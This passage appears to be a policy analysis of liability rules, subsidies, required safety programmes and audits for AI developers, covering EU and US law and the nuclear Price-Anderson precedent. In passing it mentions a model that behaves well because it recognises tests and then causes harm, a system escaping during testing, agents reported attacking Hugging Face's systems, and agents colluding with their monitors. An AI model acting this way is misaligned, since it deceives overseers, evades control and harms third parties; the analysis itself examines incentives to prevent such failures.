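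A government that has to guess should therefore worry less about the exact subsidy than about who decides what gets released. If a regulator can reliably reject bad releases, setting liability too high is the worse mistake, because it discourages good ones. If the regulator is weak or poorly informed, setting liability too low may be worse, since nothing else will stop the bad releases.

### A required standard with lower liability for those who meet it

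A government could avoid most of these guesses about developers' beliefs by requiring a particular safety programme and reducing the liability of developers that complete it. Unlike ordinary negligence law, this rule would still hold a careful developer liable for part of the harm.

Suppose a developer receives no subsidy and can pay what it owes. It bears 21% of the harm if it completes the $4.38 billion programme and 50% if it does not. Both shares include its own losses.

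| Perceived effectiveness (θ) | Expected cost if it meets the standard ($bn) | Lowest expected cost if it does not ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 23.7 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

Every developer in the table meets the standard, including the complete fatalist. The fatalist pays $4.38 billion to comply because complying cuts its expected share of the harm by $29 billion. It would still comply if developers that ignored the standard bore 26% of the harm instead of 50%, so a small difference in liability between developers that comply and those that don't can be enough.

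The first column of costs also shows how valuable a system must be before a developer will release it. The complete fatalist makes the right decision, but a developer with an accurate view would release any system worth more than $8.8 billion. Raising liability would correct this, but it would also make fatalists too reluctant to release. Staged approval works well here because no developer is more reluctant to release than society would want, so the regulator only has to reject the bad releases.

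A developer with few assets is harder to persuade to meet the standard. If the fatalist can lose at most $100 billion, it will meet the standard only if doing so leaves it liable for less than about $56 billion. Otherwise the programme costs more than the reduction in liability is worth to it. The state can help by paying for part of the required programme.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion in damages, had no other losses to fear and would owe nothing if it met the standard. Neither strict liability nor negligence could make it spend more than $0.47 billion on safety. If the state paid 60% of the cost of the required programme, the developer's share would be $1.75 billion. A complete fatalist would pay that to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion, and a developer with an accurate view would pay it because its best alternative costs $1.87 billion. The subsidy can be far below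 97% because the developer must complete the whole programme to receive either the money or the protection from liability. But the developer would then release almost anything, so the regulator's approval would matter even more.

Economists have long seen reasons to combine regulation with liability, since regulators often know less than companies about a product's risks, and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay damages. Guerreiro and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kolstad and Ulen, add that the case for precautions before deployment is stronger when harm is hard to measure or trace to one developer. An article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, argues that regulation is preferable if only one can be used, but that lawsuits would still be a useful supplement to strong regulation.

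In the worked example, the remaining liability would do little to make a complete fatalist take precautions beyond the standard. But it would give developers that think safety work is effective a reason to take useful precautions that the regulator can't see or hasn't thought of. Lower liability should also depend on how the developer carries out the programme, because otherwise a developer could qualify just by completing the paperwork.

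The standard replaces the developer's judgment about safety work with the regulator's. A regulator that thought safety work was half as effective as it really is would require $3.69 billion of spending, and the mistake would cost society only $0.3 billion. But if the regulator shared the developer's belief that misalignment cannot be prevented, it would require no spending.

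## What do present laws and funding programmes already do, and what would have to change?

No government seems to have combined liability, subsidies and required safety work into one scheme for AI developers. Europe has a new liability law that covers AI, while most American plans are still proposals. Public money for safety research exists, but it is tiny compared with what developers spend.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

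The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 settled this date, and some law firms' guides still put it a day later.)

A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A developer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that more care would have made no difference, as it might in a negligence case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

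A developer can still escape liability under the development risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence does not protect a developer that knew about the problem but could not fix it. A belief that misalignment cannot be prevented would therefore be no defence, and might even help to show that the danger was discoverable.

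A developer can't plead its own ignorance either. The explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the law refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the previous law, from 1985, in much the same way, according to Hogan Lovells' *Science update the development risks defence how future proof is it*.

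The defence is probably strongest for the misalignment that is hardest to detect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the defence depends on the particular product and defect. Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it recognises tests, then causes harm in use. The developer could argue that nobody could have found the hidden aim in this model, even though researchers knew such aims were possible. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

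Public research can therefore strengthen liability. Once someone publishes a test that reveals a certain kind of hidden aim, developers will struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered it. But if the whole industry neglects such tests, that defence may protect every firm.

National governments can narrow the defence by keeping older exceptions to it, or by removing it for specific types of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Hungary has limited its use for pharmaceuticals, and another country could do the same for the most capable AI systems. That would stop developers from using the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, but a complete fatalist would respond by releasing fewer systems rather than taking more care.

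The law also leaves out much of the harm a catastrophe would cause. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company in the position of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked, would have to rely on other laws. A developer is also exempt if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it might argue that the law doesn't cover a system that escaped during testing.

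Each EU member must also write the rules into its own law. According to Eversheds Sutherland, only Hungary and Croatia had finished by early November 2026, and 13 of the 27 had reported no significant progress. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for defective software and AI systems. The Commission's consultation runs until January 2027, with a final report expected late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

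### American tort law and the bills that would add to it

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, applies to AI unless a statute overrides it. Software companies have mostly avoided tort liability because their contracts disclaim it and because it is hard to say what care a reasonable software developer takes. But a contract with a customer doesn't bind a stranger whom the software harms.

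Many American courts decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case. The victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so a developer could argue that none existed. The developer might also cite an older doctrine that protects makers of useful but "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the early rabies vaccine, if they prepare the products properly and give adequate warnings. The doctrine fits AI catastrophes poorly, because most of the victims would never have chosen to use the product or seen the warnings.

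Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would create a federal right to sue and, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's office, would classify AI systems as products. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists several grounds for a claim. One is that the developer failed to take reasonable care in design, and a developer could answer that no reasonable precaution existed. The same answer might fail against another ground, that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, because that ground does not mention care.

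Senate negotiators discussed a different approach in September 2026. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

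A developer might still argue that no reasonable step could prevent misalignment. But it would have to tell an official this before any harm occurred, which would give the official's government a good reason to block the release, if it had the power to.

President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, because existing powers were adequate. His administration's position on liability has been less consistent:

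- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that this would fall short of full immunity. It also concerns misuse, so it would not clearly protect a developer whose system caused harm without any user's wrongdoing.
- By October the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a preference for lawsuits over new rules, but cites experts who say that American law may not cover rogue agents.
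- Later, the president's Super Intelligence Force reportedly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. The claim comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, so it needs confirmation. Such a limit would reduce the incentive to hide near misses, although it need not protect companies from victims' lawsuits.

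Some members of Congress want to expand AI developers' liability. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. A week later, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

### Should the developer or its customer be liable?

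Many AI products pass through several organisations. For example, one company trains a general model, another adapts it for hospitals, and a hospital uses it to advise patients. A law must decide which of them has to take care and which has to pay for any harm.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system before choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The system's answer is correct if its information is reliable and random if it is not. The developer can invest in reliability, but the expert can't see how much. The expert can pay to check the answer, though the check may miss a mistake.

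If the expert is liable, she has the right incentives to check the system's answer and choose the treatment, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests more, but the expert has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can be better only if it leads her to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

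Progress can also make outcomes worse in this model. Experts may stop checking a more accurate system while checks are still worthwhile, and the developer may invest less in accuracy when experts get better at checking.

The case for developer liability is weaker when the developer is fatalistic. Liability is useful because it leads developers to improve their systems, and a complete fatalist would not. Making customers liable would at least lead them to check the system's work, but this helps only if they can notice the failure in time and pay for the harm. A small business that uses an AI agent could probably do neither in a catastrophe. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay whatever damages their customers can't.

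The AI LEAD Act would place liability first on the developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that companies deploying an AI system could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The European law lets a victim claim the full loss from either the maker of the finished product or the maker of a defective component. This suits a general model built into another company's product, because the victim need not work out how the two companies should split the compensation.

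### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Minimum safety standards raise the same problem. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general developer that brings a model to some level of safety and a specialist that can then raise it. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement.

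In their simplest example, the final safety level without regulation is 0.5. If the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The general developer can then stop all of its safety work, because complying alone is still just worthwhile for the specialist. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit.

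Safety falls slightly here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will lower it whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs follow this pattern. A standard at or above the unregulated safety level can't lower safety in this way.

Rules that apply to both companies can work much better. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise the product's level to 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split of revenue both companies also earn more. Each gains from the other's safety work but can't trust the other to do it voluntarily, so the rules enforce an agreement both would want.

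Customers pay for safety in this model, so the result doesn't show how companies would respond to a risk of catastrophe. But it suggests that rules for customers alone could fail, because a developer that doubts its own safety work would welcome a reason to leave that work to someone else. Customers also can't prevent an accident that happens before they receive the AI model. Rules to prevent catastrophe therefore have to apply to the general developer, though they can also require more of its customers.

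### The nuclear precedent for capped liability

Nuclear power is the main American example of limited liability for a possible catastrophe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The government promised another $500 million, and operators owed nothing beyond that total. Congress later made the industry pay the government's share for commercial reactors, and in 2024 it extended the law for 40 years.

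| Layer of cover for a large commercial reactor | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident at any covered reactor | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first two layers provide about $16 billion. In a severe accident, operators must waive the defence that they were not at fault, so they can't plead that the accident was unpreventable. The cover also extends to suppliers, so victims don't need to find out which company made the faulty part.

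Critics say the cap is a hidden subsidy and makes operators less careful. A federal district court accepted this argument in the 1970s and ruled the cap unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that an operator would still have a strong reason to avoid an accident because it could lose its plant and go bankrupt.

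The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports part of the court's reasoning. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. But the liability payments do little to reward care, because after an accident a careful operator can owe as much in the second layer as the operator that caused it. Sharing these payments gives operators a reason to watch one another, but the risk of losing their licence and the value of their plant probably matters more.

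An AI developer may have less of its own to lose, since it could withdraw a faulty model and train another. In the worked example, which uses illustrative figures, a developer with an accurate view that could lose at most $16 billion would spend only $0.25 billion on safety. A similar cap for AI would therefore also need a strong regulator.

The AI industry also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Operators of about 95 reactors support the nuclear fund, while five leading AI developers would each have to pledge about $3 billion to provide the same second layer. Hyperdimensional suggests nuclear insurance as a possible long-term model for catastrophic AI risks, but only as those risks become better understood.

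### Grants and tax relief

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays for alignment research outright. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million and offered computing power and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, partly because OpenAI contributed. The whole fund was less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day in the first half of 2026.

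The project's agenda includes work that companies have neglected. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers how people could safely use an AI model they know is misaligned, and how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them. The count of company papers described earlier included none on controlling misaligned systems. But the economics agenda concerns the incentives of AI agents, not those of the companies that build them, so it doesn't address whether better evidence would change how much a fatalist spends on safety.

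Tax relief goes to the developers themselves. The UK's main research scheme gives companies a taxable credit of 20% of their research costs, which is worth about 15% of those costs after corporation tax at the main rate. In the worked example, a 15% subsidy would add $0.16 billion to the safety budget of a developer that already spends money on safety, but it would add nothing if θ is 0.1.

Tax relief for research is just as generous to work that makes AI more powerful, so it does not make safety work cheaper relative to capability work. It may even favour capability research, because the American research credit excludes routine testing and most research after commercial production begins, so monitoring a finished model may not qualify. The credit is also worth less to a company with no taxable profit, which usually has to save it for later years.

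A government could offer a higher rate for safety work, but tax inspectors would then have to deal with the relabelling problem described earlier.

### What an audit could certify

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and California's registry of auditors could help developers and regulators find someone to do them. Neither would be a sufficient basis for granting a subsidy or reducing liability unless the law also specified what the auditor had to certify.

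An auditor certifying safety spending would need a common definition of safety work and continuous records of staff time and computing power, not a one-week estimate like Anthropic's. The auditor could check those records against computing logs, but could not tell from the logs whether an experiment had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

An auditor could more easily certify that a developer had completed a specific list of precautions, such as running certain tests, monitoring its agents and allowing outside experts to look for new failures. Such certification would suit a required safety programme better than a subsidy for anything the developer classed as safety, but someone would still have to keep the list up to date.

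Passing an audit would not settle a negligence case either. American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, not proof of it. Hyperdimensional proposes a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for companies that follow recognised best practices. In Europe, failing an audit would hurt a developer more than passing one would help. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a relevant safety requirement, unless the company proves otherwise, but a product that meets every requirement can still be defective.

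### Lower liability without leaving victims unpaid

European countries can't simply reduce a developer's liability when it completes a required programme. The European law forbids national rules that limit what a company owes an injured person, and its recitals specifically reject financial ceilings. The EU would have to amend the law before a country could apply the previous section's liability shares to the harms it covers.

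A country might get a similar result by repaying part of the damages to the developer. With a liability share of 22%, for example, a developer that owed $100 billion would pay victims in full and, if it had completed the programme, recover $78 billion from the state. But the developer would need enough money to pay first, unless the state paid victims directly, and the EU would have to approve the arrangement under its rules on state aid. European policy also leans against public backing, since the law allows compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but preferably without government money.

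The United States has more freedom to design such a scheme, because Congress can limit liability by statute, as it did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act. That act limits an operator's liability even when the operator has been careless. For AI, Congress would need to limit a developer's liability only if an independent auditor confirms that the developer has done the required safety work.
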